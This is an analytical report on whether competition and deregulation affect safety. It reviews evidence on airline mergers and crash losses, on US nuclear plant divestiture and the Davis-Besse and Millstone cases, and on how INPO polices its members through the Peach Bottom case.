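Research on these mergers offers little evidence about safety, because it mostly measures fares and delays. GAO reviewed 40 studies of mergers completed between 2005 and 2016. The three strongest studies of fares found increases of 1 to 8 percent on routes where the merging airlines had competed. Another study followed three airlines as they combined their operations, and found that their average delays grew by 11 to 34 percent of the industry average over two years. In two of the three cases, the extra delays generally faded within about two years. Merging two groups of pilots and mechanics could also cause confusion that affects safety, but delays are not evidence that flights were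 less safe. In the late 1990s, Button likewise found no large body of rigorous evidence on how airline alliances affected safety.

Stamolampros's study of fuel prices and accidents, described earlier, also related accidents to market concentration. It measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the airlines' percentage market shares. A market of ten equal airlines would score 1,000, and a market of four would score 2,500. The US domestic industry averaged 1,045 over 1990–2014. In the main model, a 1 percent rise in the index was associated with about 2.8 percent fewer accidents and serious incidents in the same month. The 95 percent confidence interval includes zero, running from 5.7 percent fewer to 0.1 percent more, but the link was statistically significant in several other versions of the model.

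This is weak evidence that concentration makes flying safer. The model relates accidents to month-to-month changes in concentration, but a merger would probably take years to change training or maintenance. Monthly concentration also shifts when airlines adjust their schedules, which may happen in seasons when flying is more or less dangerous. Because the index covers the whole country, it cannot show whether airlines that face fewer rivals on their own routes are safer.

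### The recent accident record

Accident rates fell again after the flat years that worried Savage. Large airlines had 2.98 accidents per million departures in 1992–96, including 0.34 fatal ones. In 2002–04, US airlines had fewer than 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights. After the crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo in February 2009, US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without another crash that killed many people. Most of the big mergers took place early in that period, but airlines and the FAA also did a great deal of joint safety work then, including through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, so the timing does not show that the mergers improved safety.

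That run ended in January 2025, when an American Eagle regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The jet's 60 passengers were among nearly 850 million people who flew on domestic flights that year, which works out to about one death per 14 million passengers. The average risk in 1992–96 was about one death per 4 million boardings. In November 2025 a UPS cargo jet crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, after its left engine came off during take-off, killing the three crew members and more than ten people on the ground.

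The risk of a collision with a military helicopter in crowded airspace depends mainly on how the government manages that airspace, a weakness that Moses and Savage stressed. The loss of an engine raises questions about design, inspection and maintenance, where an airline's spending can make a difference. Neither accident by itself is evidence that competition made airlines careless.

### Losses after a crash

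If customers and investors punished unsafe airlines heavily, competition could improve safety even without inspectors. Economists have measured this punishment by how far an airline's share price falls relative to the market after a crash. This drop is an estimate of the future profit investors expect the airline to lose.

Airlines' share prices fall modestly after fatal accidents. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied 74 fatal accidents over 1962–85. After the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3 percent on the next trading day and 1.5 percent over two days. Rose puts this loss at about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found a larger two-day fall, 2.3 percent or about $31 million, after crashes caused by pilot error. Higher insurance premiums explained a third to a half of their estimated loss. The fall was about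 half as large when the airline was not to blame, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This incentive is weak, as a rough calculation shows. An airline with 300,000 departures a year would have had a fatal accident about once a decade at the 1992–96 rate. If each accident cost shareholders $31 million, their expected loss would be about $3 million a year. A programme that cut the risk by a tenth would save them only about $0.3 million a year, although a single crash can kill more than a hundred people.

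Passengers react to crashes, but not for long. Borenstein and Zimmerman found almost no loss of demand after crashes before deregulation. For 13 crashes in 1978–85, they estimated that the airline involved lost 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, spread over four months. This might mean that competition made passengers readier to punish an airline, as the reputation models suggest, but the estimate was barely significant. They also found little sign that rivals gained the lost customers. A study of Taiwan cited by Savage found that an airline lost about 22 percent of its monthly demand for two and a half months after a crash, and that other airlines temporarily lost about 5 percent.

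Manufacturers seem to suffer more, though much of the evidence comes from one disaster. Andrew Chalk's 1987 study found that a manufacturer's shares fell by about 4 percent, or $21 million, after accidents that a fault in the aircraft helped cause. That average includes the American Airlines DC-10 crash in Chicago in 1979. McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10, lost about 10 percent of its market value in the four days after the crash and another 10 percent when the FAA grounded the aircraft. Chalk found no significant losses for Boeing or Lockheed after accidents to their aircraft.

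Rose doubted that the DC-10 case showed the power of reputation. Investors may have feared that the FAA would order expensive changes to the aircraft, in which case the punishment came from the regulator. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, McDonnell Douglas's shares hardly moved. In a sample of 14 routes, about a third of passengers who booked in the first two weeks avoided DC-10 flights, but within eight weeks bookings had almost recovered.

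Reputation may still keep airlines careful even if the penalties after a crash are small. Passengers know that even a careful airline can have a crash, so one accident may do little to change their opinion of it. Rose concluded that studies of crashes cannot distinguish a market in which reputation keeps airlines careful from one in which passengers barely notice safety.

### Why airlines rarely advertise safety

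Savage argues that passengers can recognise a "notorious" airline but cannot rank the ordinary ones by safety. Crashes are too rare, and their causes often too unusual, to show which of two large airlines is safer. Better indicators, such as engine shutdowns and pilot deviations, are hard for passengers to find and interpret.

Advertising could in principle solve this problem, but an airline that promotes its safety record also reminds people of crashes and may put them off flying. Airlines instead hint at safety, for example by mentioning their mechanics' experience, and compete on things passengers can easily compare, like schedules and frequent-flyer benefits. FAA rules also limit how much less safe an airline can be than its rivals, which leaves less of a difference to advertise.

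Safety plays a larger part in competition where the differences between airlines are obvious. Barnett's study of flights in 2000–07, cited by Savage, estimated the risk of death at about 1 in 14 million on airlines from traditional first-world countries and 1 in 800,000 on those from the least safe group of developing countries. Where airlines from both groups fly the same intercontinental routes, passengers can choose between these levels of risk. Savage found no research on how much extra they will pay to fly with the safer airline.

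## Nuclear plants after sale to competitive power companies

Between 1999 and 2007, price-regulated utilities transferred 48 of the 103 US reactors to merchant generators, which earn money only while a reactor runs. The reactors then produced much more electricity. There is no good evidence that they became less safe, and economists disagree about whether they became safer. The best-known cases in which cost pressure damaged safety occurred at plants that utilities still owned, and the NRC's routine indicators gave little warning of them.

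### From guaranteed returns to market prices

Until the end of 1998, traditional utilities owned every US reactor. When a reactor stopped, its owner ran more expensive plants instead and usually recovered the extra cost from customers. Davis and Wolfram explain that state commissions could refuse to allow this but rarely did, because they found it hard to tell bad management from bad luck and did not want to appear to push owners to compromise safety. Some states tried to strengthen the incentive to keep reactors running without changing who owned them. From 1988, for example, the owner of California's Diablo Canyon plant received a fixed price for each kilowatt-hour the plant produced, and its output rose substantially.

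Utilities transferred 36 reactors between July 1999 and November 2002, and another 12 between 2004 and 2007. Entergy, Exelon and NextEra together came to control more than a third of US nuclear capacity. When FirstEnergy transferred its Ohio reactors from its regulated utilities to a merchant subsidiary in 2005, the pricing changed but the parent company stayed the same.

For a merchant generator, each hour that a reactor is shut costs approximately

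capacity × (electricity price − fuel cost)

A two-reactor, 2,000-megawatt plant selling power at $60 per megawatt-hour loses $120,000 of revenue for each hour that both reactors are shut. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, describes this sum as profit, because staff and most other costs stay the same when the plant stops. But the plant saves about $7 per megawatt-hour on fuel, so the loss is closer to $106,000, or $53,000 per reactor.

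These losses give the owner a reason to prevent breakdowns. Suppose a repair would remove a 10 percent chance of a 30-day breakdown at one of the reactors. The breakdown would cost $38 million in lost profit, so the repair is worth up to $3.8 million to a merchant generator, even if the fault could never hurt anyone. A utility that can pass the loss on to its customers gains almost nothing from the same repair. If the price of electricity fell to $30, the repair would be worth up to $1.7 million to the merchant generator.

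The same losses make it expensive to shut down a reactor to look for faults. A five-day inspection shutdown would cost $6.4 million. If the worst likely result of a fault is a 30-day breakdown, the inspection pays for itself only if it has at least a 17 percent chance of preventing one. If the NRC would keep a damaged reactor shut for a year, a 1.4 percent chance is enough. A merchant generator's incentive to be careful therefore depends heavily on how the NRC would respond to a fault.

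### Higher output after the sales

Davis and Wolfram found that operating performance rose by about 10 percent after the sales. The 2011 version of their study used monthly output from 1970 to 2009 and an equation of the form

output = reactor effect + month effect + age effect + β · sold

Output is a percentage of the reactor's design capacity, and "sold" is 1 after a transfer and 0 before it. The reactor and month effects make this a difference-in-differences comparison like Hausman's, so β measures how much more output rose at the sold reactors than at the others.

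β was 6.5 percentage points with only the month effects in the equation. Adding the reactor effects raised it to 10.4 points, because the reactors that utilities later sold had performed worse than average in the 1980s and 1990s. Adding each reactor's age lowered it to 10.2 points, which is about 42 billion kilowatt-hours a year, worth some $2.5 billion.

The sold reactors had performed poorly before, so they might have recovered without being sold. Ten reactors had outages of a year or more in 1996–98, and utilities later sold seven of them. When Davis and Wolfram left out these long outages, the estimated gain shrank somewhat but remained large and statistically significant. Owners could also rarely choose to sell only the reactors with the most room for improvement, because states generally made the decision. In every state except Michigan, either all the reactors changed status or none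 did. Leaving out the Northeast, where more than half of the sold reactors are, gave almost the same result.

Most of the gain came from less time offline. In daily records for 1999–2009, sold reactors ran for 13 or 14 more days a year than they otherwise would have, which cut their time offline by about a third. Outages were an estimated 8 percent less frequent and 30 percent shorter, but neither estimate is precise. The abstract of the 2011 working paper attributes the gain to both changes, while the abstract of the 2012 article attributes it mainly to shorter outages. Owners also added about 2 percent to the reactors' maximum capacity. *Deregulation and Investment in Generation Capacity* (Lei, Tsai and Kleit, 2017) likewise found that deregulated owners were more likely to invest in such increases. The owners did not run the reactors harder from day to day. Over 2005–09, sold and unsold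 reactors both averaged 98 percent of capacity while operating.

Shorter outages could result from better planning or from skipped maintenance. The gains were largest in May and November, when many reactors stop to refuel and their owners do most of the maintenance. The new owners also seem to have cut staff faster. At six sold plants with comparable data, employment fell by 18 percent between the late 1990s and 2002, compared with about 6.5 percent at 24 utility plants. If the owners had been skipping essential maintenance, breakdowns should eventually have offset the time saved, but the sold reactors spent less time offline than the others in every year from 2004 to 2009. This is some evidence of better management, though it cannot rule out slow damage that had not yet stopped a reactor.

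Later research confirms the gain in output but suggests that it depended on how countries changed their electricity markets. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, found the same gain with more years of data. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, extended the analysis to almost all the world's nuclear plants and found large improvements in the United States and Canada but modest or no improvement elsewhere. Benson had expected the strongest effects where a plant's owner keeps the extra revenue from running it well. Separating a plant from its utility on paper, as South Korea did in 2001, does not necessarily let anyone keep that revenue.

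### The effect of fleet size

Nuclear operators consolidated as reactors were sold. In the mid-1990s the average reactor's operator ran fewer than three other reactors, and by the end of 2009 it ran more than six others. But some utilities merged without selling their reactors, and Entergy owned both merchant reactors in the North and price-regulated ones in the South. These exceptions allowed Davis and Wolfram to estimate the effects of sales and consolidation separately.

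Each additional reactor in the fleet was associated with 0.48 percentage points more output, though this estimate was not statistically significant in the main version of the model. The estimate was larger and clearer among reactors that utilities never sold, so it was not due to the good results of the big merchant companies. At 0.48 points each, three or four more reactors would add about 1.5 to 2 points, a small part of the total gain, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the change in ownership and pricing rather than fleet size.

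A larger fleet could have practical advantages. A company with one reactor may rely on contractors for refuelling, which happens about every eighteen months, while a company with ten can keep its own trained team busy. Managers can also share what they learn. At FirstEnergy, plant operators held a conference call at 7:30 every morning to discuss potential problems. However, the consolidation estimates measure electricity output rather than safety.

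Before the sales began, the NRC roughly compared safety performance across types of ownership. *Performance Issues Related to Ownership Structure* (Callan, 1997) sorted 108 reactors into five groups by whether one utility, several utilities or a government body owned the plant, and whether a separate company operated it. At the time, the NRC periodically rated each plant from 1 (best) to 3 and kept a "watch list" of plants that needed closer attention.

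The study was prompted by an arrangement in which a company had a single plant and several utility owners. Callan saw no readily apparent link between that arrangement and performance, though only three reactors had it. Removing the profit motive evidently did not guarantee good performance, since the nine government-owned reactors had the worst average ratings, 1.95 for operations and 2.11 for maintenance. Reactors that belonged to a single private utility averaged 1.60 and 1.78.

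Callan did not group the reactors by company size, but the data include Commonwealth Edison of Illinois, then the largest US nuclear operator. Its six plants had an average operations rating of 1.88, worse than the overall average of 1.63. It ran 11 percent of the reactors but accounted for 29 percent of running reactors' appearances on the watch list. These poor results in the 1990s show that a large fleet alone does not produce good management. In 2000 the company became part of Exelon, which Davis and Wolfram name among the companies that achieved the highest operating efficiency in the industry's history.

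### Unsafe events at the sold reactors

Davis and Wolfram also counted scrams, which fell by an estimated 30 percent after divestiture. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 65 percent fewer to 5 percent more, so a large increase is unlikely, but the decrease could be due to chance. Their daily data begin in 1999, so many reactors have only a year or two of data before their sale. A simple plot shows scrams falling steadily at both sold and unsold reactors, with little sign of a growing gap between them.

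Hausman provides the most thorough study of safety after the sales. Initiating events, fires, escalated enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses all fell at the sold reactors relative to reactors that were not sold. Hausman describes the estimates as noisy but reports that different versions of the model gave similar results. In the 2014 article, Hausman concludes that safety improved, a more confident conclusion than in a 2011 working paper, where Hausman wrote that safety "did not deteriorate, and in some cases increased".

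The reactors also ran for 13 or 14 more days a year, and this extra operating time, about 4 percent, gave them more chance to malfunction. A reactor with the same number of malfunctions as before would have had about 4 percent fewer per operating day. Yearly counts therefore slightly understate any improvement in events that happen only while a reactor is running.

Two of the four measures could have improved for reasons unrelated to accident risk. Workers receive most of their radiation dose during refuelling and maintenance, so shorter outages can reduce doses even if the reactor is no safer. Enforcement depends partly on politics. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, NRC fines and recorded infractions dropped markedly by the late 1990s, after pressure from Congress. This drop would distort Hausman's comparison if it affected the sold reactors differently from the others.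 Most of the sold reactors are in the Northeast and Midwest, while two-thirds of the others are in the South, and different NRC regional offices inspect them. If the offices inspecting the sold reactors eased enforcement more, those reactors could appear to have improved more than they did.

Hausman attributes the results to the cost of outages, which led merchant generators to improve management and maintenance to keep their reactors running. These improvements also prevented unsafe events. This explanation depends on a regulator willing and able to shut an unsafe plant. Hausman also cautions that limited liability weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe, a risk that the four measures do not directly measure.

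Plants close to retirement are another exception. If the repair in the earlier example removes a 10 percent chance of a 30-day breakdown every year, it saves an expected $38 million, ignoring interest, at a reactor with ten more years to run, but only $3.8 million at one that will close in a year. If the repair costs $10 million, the owner of the second reactor has no financial reason to make it. Hausman's results come mainly from reactors that could expect years of high profits, so they may not apply to a plant about to close.

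### The dispute over initiating events

Lei and Tsai's corrections made the estimated effect of divestiture on initiating events much smaller. They also found that the effect depended on data from 2008 and 2009. When they left out those two years, or used only data from before 2008, the effect was no longer robustly statistically significant.

Dropping two years of data would make any estimate less precise, but probably not by enough to explain this result. Those two years contain roughly a quarter of the reactor-years after a sale in data that end in 2009, so dropping them increases the margin of error by about a sixth. An effect of the same size in every year should usually remain statistically significant, unless it was barely significant to begin with. The apparent improvement in initiating events therefore seems to have come largely from 2008 and 2009.

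That pattern could reflect a real improvement that appeared late, since new owners may need several years to retrain staff and replace equipment, and utilities did not transfer the last 12 reactors until 2004–07. But two unusually good years at the sold reactors, or two bad ones at the others, would produce the same pattern. Data from after 2009 could help distinguish between these explanations.

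Hausman (2019) replied to Lei and Tsai in *Comment*, a two-page article in the same volume of the journal. Lei and Tsai's criticism concerns initiating events, so it does not directly challenge the findings on fires, enforcement and radiation doses. But initiating events are the measure closest to reactor operation, and the enforcement and dose results are a poor substitute because they have alternative explanations. Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that routine malfunctions did not increase greatly after the sales, but only weak evidence that they decreased.

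### Cost pressure at Maine Yankee and Millstone

Plants with regulated prices also faced cost pressure. Ten New England utilities owned Maine Yankee, the single-plant company that had prompted Callan's comparison, and a federal agency set the price of its power. The company kept no earnings, and its owners had to pay from their own budgets for unexpected work beyond a $5 million fund. In October 1996 an NRC assessment team found weak testing, poor identification of problems and equipment in declining condition. The team named two root causes. One was "economic pressure to be a low-cost energy producer", which had limited the money for repairs and improvements. The other was a failure to question whether problems that managers considered minor might be serious. The owners closed the plant permanently in 1997.

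Northeast Utilities, which ran the three Millstone reactors in Connecticut, is the most closely studied case. Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal argue in *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (2005) that senior managers held down spending on the nuclear plants to prepare for a competitive electricity market, and that unresolved problems built up at the plants. An engineer, George Galatis, objected to the way staff moved used fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, which breached the plant's licence. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996.

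All three reactors had shut down by the end of that month, and the NRC would not let them restart until it was satisfied with the company's corrections. Unit 3 returned to service in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never ran again.

A merchant generator would have had strong reasons to avoid such a shutdown. Units 2 and 3 together had a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, the same as the plant in the earlier example. If power sold for $60 per megawatt-hour and the units would otherwise have run 90 percent of the time, a year without them would cost about $850 million after subtracting the fuel saved. Cutting maintenance to save $20 million a year would then be worthwhile only if it raised the yearly chance of such a shutdown by less than 2.4 percentage points.

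That calculation deters managers only if they recognise the risk. The savings appear in the accounts immediately, but the damage builds up over years and may not become public until other managers are in charge. Market pricing raises the cost of a shutdown, but it also raises the reward for cutting expenses, since the owner keeps the savings. Northeast Utilities cut costs because it expected competition, before it had to bear the full cost of shutting down its reactors. The riskiest period may therefore be the approach to deregulation, when managers are already cutting costs but can still hope to pass the cost of outages on to customers.

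Cases like this also affect the statistical studies. Two of the long outages that Davis and Wolfram examined were at Millstone, which Northeast Utilities sold to Dominion in 2001. Their main estimate counts the reactors' recovery as part of the benefit of the sale. They defend this choice by arguing that market pricing encourages owners to prevent such outages. But if preparing for competition helped cause the outages, a comparison that starts from those years credits deregulation with repairing some of the damage it caused.

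### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel head that covers the reactor. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, roughly three-eighths of an inch thick, held back the high-pressure water inside. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and depended on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

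The corrosion had developed over several years. Staff had seen boric acid deposits on the head during earlier refuelling outages but had not removed all of them or found the source. FirstEnergy's investigation blamed a management focus on production and a habit of doing the minimum that regulations required.

The cost of an outage also affected the timing of the discovery. In August 2001 the NRC warned owners of similar reactors about cracked nozzles, and its staff wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to keep Davis-Besse running until its planned refuelling at the end of March, and they agreed on mid-February. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a separate three-week shutdown would have cost a reactor of that size about $24 million. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy had strongly influenced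 the agency's decision.

Hausman's explanation relies on a regulator that will close an unsafe plant. The NRC says it must ensure that economic pressures do not reduce safety margins, but at Davis-Besse the owner's financial interest influenced the NRC as well as the owner.

After the NRC learned of the damage, it did not let Davis-Besse restart until March 2004. In two years offline, a reactor of that size would lose about $750 million in sales at the same price, again assuming it would otherwise have run 90 percent of the time. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history. The lost sales were a far greater penalty than the fine, but the risk of losing them did not prevent the damage because the managers had not understood how serious the leak was.

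FirstEnergy's regulated utilities still owned Davis-Besse, so it was not yet a merchant plant, although Ohio had begun to open its electricity market in 2001. FirstEnergy also operated three other reactors, and Northeast Utilities had run five when Millstone's troubles became public, so both companies had some of the supposed advantages of a fleet. These cases show how cost pressure can damage safety, but not how often it does. Researchers studied them because something had gone wrong, and nobody has studied the companies that cut costs without harm as closely.

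### What the routine indicators had shown

Millstone's scram record made it look safer than average. The table gives figures for the three plants from Callan's 1997 comparison. The ratings are averages over five or six NRC assessments. The last two columns compare each reactor with others of a similar design, and a positive number means a better record.

| Reactor | Operations rating (1 is best) | Maintenance rating (1 is best) | Scrams | Safety system failures |
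|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Millstone 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 | +0.90 | −0.45 |
| Millstone 2 | 1.80 | 2.20 | +0.45 | −0.56 |
| Millstone 3 | 2.00 | 1.60 | +0.45 | −0.62 |
| Davis-Besse | 1.80 | 1.40 | +0.45 | +0.26 |
| Average of all reactors | 1.63 | 1.80 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

Maine Yankee had the best possible average rating for operations, although the special assessment found serious weaknesses. Millstone's ratings were mostly close to the industry average. Each of its reactors had been on the watch list three times, but in two of those cases the reactor was already shut down and needed the NRC's permission to restart.

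Safety system failures gave some warning. All three Millstone reactors had more of them than their peers, and Units 1 and 2 also had more problems with design and construction. These measures are more closely related to what had gone wrong than scram counts are, because a neglected backup system can fail a test without causing a scram. But Callan's report appeared a year after the shutdown, and reactors cannot scram while they are shut down. Its figures for recent trends may also partly reflect the extra scrutiny Millstone received.

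Davis-Besse did well on every trend that Callan reported, including forced outages, and the NRC had once named it a superior performer. Those figures were five years old when workers found the cavity, but newer ones showed no problem either. Before the discovery, all of Davis-Besse's indicators were green, the best colour in the system that the NRC introduced in 2000. INPO's inspectors had also missed the cavity. The slow leak on top of the reactor did not interrupt production, so it did not affect measures based on interruptions.

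A study of initiating events would have counted the year before the discovery as uneventful. The danger became clear only when engineers calculated what the damage could have led to. In 2004 NRC staff estimated that the reactor's condition had carried about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over that year, which is 6,000 times the threshold for an accident precursor.

The NRC had earlier tried to measure the management weaknesses behind such events. Its research director, Ashok Thadani, said at the *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 503rd Meeting* in June 2003 that studies of how nuclear companies' organisation affected safety had begun in the mid-1980s. The agency later ended the work because the subject was difficult and it was unclear where the research would lead. Thadani's office had also reviewed 37 of the most important events of 1992–97. It found that human factors had contributed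 to many of them, and that companies had repeated errors they should already have corrected.

The meeting was a workshop on "safety culture", a term an international advisory group coined after the Chernobyl accident to describe an organisation's commitment to safety. Davis-Besse had made the subject urgent. George Apostolakis, who chaired the workshop, opened it by admitting that he still did not know what a good safety culture was.

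## How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations polices its members

INPO inspects and grades every commercial nuclear plant in the United States, but it does not publish the grades and has no legal power to close a plant. Its influence depends on the pride of chief executives, the industry's insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) power to order a shutdown. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO warned the owner for more than two years with little success, and the company's top executives left only after the NRC closed the plant.

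### Why utilities founded INPO

Utilities created INPO in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they feared that an accident at another company could close their own plants. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", and Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) argues that banks feel this threat less. Electricity has other sources, so a government can close every reactor after one accident, but most people think the economy cannot do without banks.

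INPO gave the utilities a way to check on one another, because fear alone does not solve the free-rider problem described earlier. Its founders considered a board of outsiders but decided the industry would not accept such a board's authority. In 2007 INPO's board consisted of twelve chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, so the people whose plants INPO judges also govern it.

Membership is voluntary, but every company legally responsible for running a US commercial plant has belonged since the start, according to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Members' dues paid for most of its 2007 budget of $81.6 million, or about $0.8 million per reactor. The merchant reactor in the earlier example would lose that much in 15 hours offline.

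### Standards, visits and grades

INPO starts with written standards called performance objectives and criteria. It drafts them with the industry and sets them above NRC requirements, so that even good plants find them hard to meet consistently. It makes no allowance for a member's particular constraints, such as a union agreement. More detailed guidelines describe ways to meet the standards, but a plant may use other methods that achieve the same purpose.

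A team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant about every two years. It includes INPO staff, operators from other utilities, employees of the host company and an executive adviser from the industry. They examine operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, and they watch the control room crew handle exercises in a simulator. They also judge the plant's managers and its safety culture. In 2006 utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments such as these visits. Working operators may notice shortcuts that an outsider would miss, and they can take good ideas back to their own plants. But visitors know that people from the same small industry will inspect their plants too, which could make them lenient.

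After the visit, INPO gives the company a written report and meets its chief executive to disclose the plant's grade, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a "substantially reduced" margin of safety). At that meeting, the team can also raise concerns based on intuition rather than firm evidence, in the hope that managers will act before performance declines.

INPO then reveals the grades to all the chief executives at a private annual meeting. One of them told Rees that Zack Pate, INPO's president, showed slides listing the utilities by name. Those with a 1 came first and received praise and a plaque. When Pate reached the 4s and 5s, he discussed their problems frankly, and their chief executives grew uneasy. "We all want to be a one," said the executive, who called the method "management by embarrassment".

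### Weak plants, training and shared experience

The company must answer each criticism in writing and say what it will do, and the next inspection team checks whether the remedy worked. INPO also helps plants between inspections. It made 289 assistance visits in 2006, most at a plant's request. If a plant does badly over several inspections or declines sharply, INPO can appoint a board of INPO and industry executives to review the plant's progress regularly.

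If the company still resists, INPO's chief executive approaches the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which it had never done by 2007. Every four to six years, INPO also inspects the headquarters of companies with several plants, because poor decisions there can affect all the plants.

A separate body, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, decides whether a plant's training is good enough. Five members hear each case, and no more than two may come from utilities. The board reviews each training programme every four years and can put it on probation or withdraw its accreditation. In 2006 it renewed 148 of 160 programmes and put the other 12, at two plants, on probation for six months. The NRC accepts accreditation as one way to meet its own training rules.

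Plants must also tell INPO about their malfunctions and mistakes. They send more than 2,000 reports a year, or 30 to 40 per plant, usually within 50 days of the event. INPO's analysts pick out events that could recur elsewhere and warn the other plants. When one plant found damage to a cylinder in an emergency diesel generator, for example, others could inspect their own generators before they failed. For the most important events, including the corrosion at Davis-Besse, INPO issues recommendations that every plant must consider and act on.

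Companies that began competing to sell power when electricity markets opened still share safety information through INPO. They keep cost and marketing data to themselves and may not use what they learn through INPO for commercial advantage.

### What gives INPO its force

An inspection deters a careless owner only if something unpleasant may follow. Suppose an owner saves g dollars a year by cutting care, INPO visits every T years, and each visit has a probability d of detecting the cut. The saving is not worthwhile if the penalty F satisfies

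F ≥ g · T / d

In the earlier example of twenty plants with separate owners, an owner that broke the agreement alone saved about $2 million a year. If the Institute visited every two years and had a 50 percent chance of detecting the breach each time, a penalty of $8 million would offset the saving. A shutdown costs far more. TMI-Alert's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by a local campaign group, reports that the plant's owner said in August 1988 that its shutdown had cost more than $90 million. If detection led to a loss of that size even one time in eleven, the expected penalty would exceed $8 million. But the threat of a shutdown deters managers only if they believe the warnings they receive.

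Suspension would also make it harder for a member to get insurance, according to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Utilities founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) in 1980, and it insures every US nuclear plant, according to Wikipedia's *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*. NEIL is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, so its members help to pay for one another's losses. They have told INPO to let NEIL read their inspection reports, which NEIL checks for anything that could affect whether it can insure a plant.

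That could also cause trouble with the government, because the NRC requires plant owners to carry property insurance and report on it. The policies in *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (2007), one such report from STP Nuclear Operating Company in Texas, came from NEIL. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026) reports that INPO's standards still influence whether insurers will cover a reactor and what they charge. But as of 2007 INPO had never suspended a member, so the full threat was untested.

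The NRC's power to close plants is the most serious threat. INPO cannot order a shutdown, but Taylor and Wolak report that it has pressed owners several times to shut a plant, delay a restart or replace managers. An owner that refuses risks the NRC finding the same problem and ordering the plant to close.

### Peach Bottom

The case of Philadelphia Electric's two reactors at Peach Bottom tested all these pressures. Much of the evidence comes from a letter that Pate sent to the company's directors in January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC. NRC records confirm the main events, except for INPO's private dealings with the company.

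In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" and told the company's two top executives. INPO brought the next inspection forward to December 1985 and graded the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, Lee Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again after senior managers reacted defensively. In March 1986 operators mishandled the control rods that regulate the reactor. Pate went to Philadelphia to complain that the company had not trained its operators on similar mistakes at other plants. INPO shares plants' experience so that its members can provide such training.

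The NRC was worried too. In June 1985 its inspector saw a reactor operator at the controls with his eyes closed and head tilted back. The operator claimed he had pretended to be asleep to trick the inspector. A year later the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors. Thomas Murley, who ran the NRC's reactor office, described both events in a briefing to members of Congress, which the NRC filed with Gutierrez (1987), *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*. In November 1986 the NRC's chairman met Everett privately to express concern.

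INPO's inspection that autumn found some improvement and raised the grade to 4. Then, on 24 March 1987, the NRC received a report that operators were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Unit 2 had already stopped for refuelling. Murley said that the sleeping was widespread and had gone on for some time, and that shift supervisors and operations managers knew about it. Pate's history mentions no earlier discovery by INPO. Gutierrez also recorded a second-hand allegation that an operator had twice had to wake an NRC inspector in the control room.

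At Everett's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate then told a committee of directors that the company's basic approach had not changed and that any improvement was unlikely to last. In September the executives told the NRC that the problems were mainly at the plant, although the panel, INPO and the head of the company's own consultants all blamed headquarters as well. The NRC did not accept the executives' account.

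INPO inspected the plant again that month and returned it to grade 5. When its team presented further criticisms in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to let INPO read its internal investigation until Pate insisted. The interviews included accounts of video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

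Pate wrote to the directors on 11 January 1988. His letter called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to TMI-Alert. When Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January, he wrote that senior managers accepted full responsibility but that the letter raised no new issues of substance. TMI-Alert dates Austin's resignation to 3 February and Everett's retirement to 13 April. A later NRC transcript confirms that Joseph Paquette was the company's new chairman and chief executive. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989, two years after the shutdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

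Taylor and Wolak, following Rees, credit the industry panel's criticism with leading the directors to push the top managers into "early retirement". They add that observers often cite the case as the first proof that INPO could hold a company to its recommendations. The dates suggest a more limited success, because INPO's private warnings had not changed the company by the time the NRC closed the plant, and the executives stayed for another ten months. By then the shutdown was costing millions of dollars a month, and the state utility commission had ordered a rate cut of $37 million a year until the plant restarted. The NRC had also objected that the recovery plan ignored the failures of senior managers. INPO's main contribution was to bypass the executives and tell the directors that their managers were the problem. Nobody can know whether the directors would have acted on that advice while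 the plant was running.

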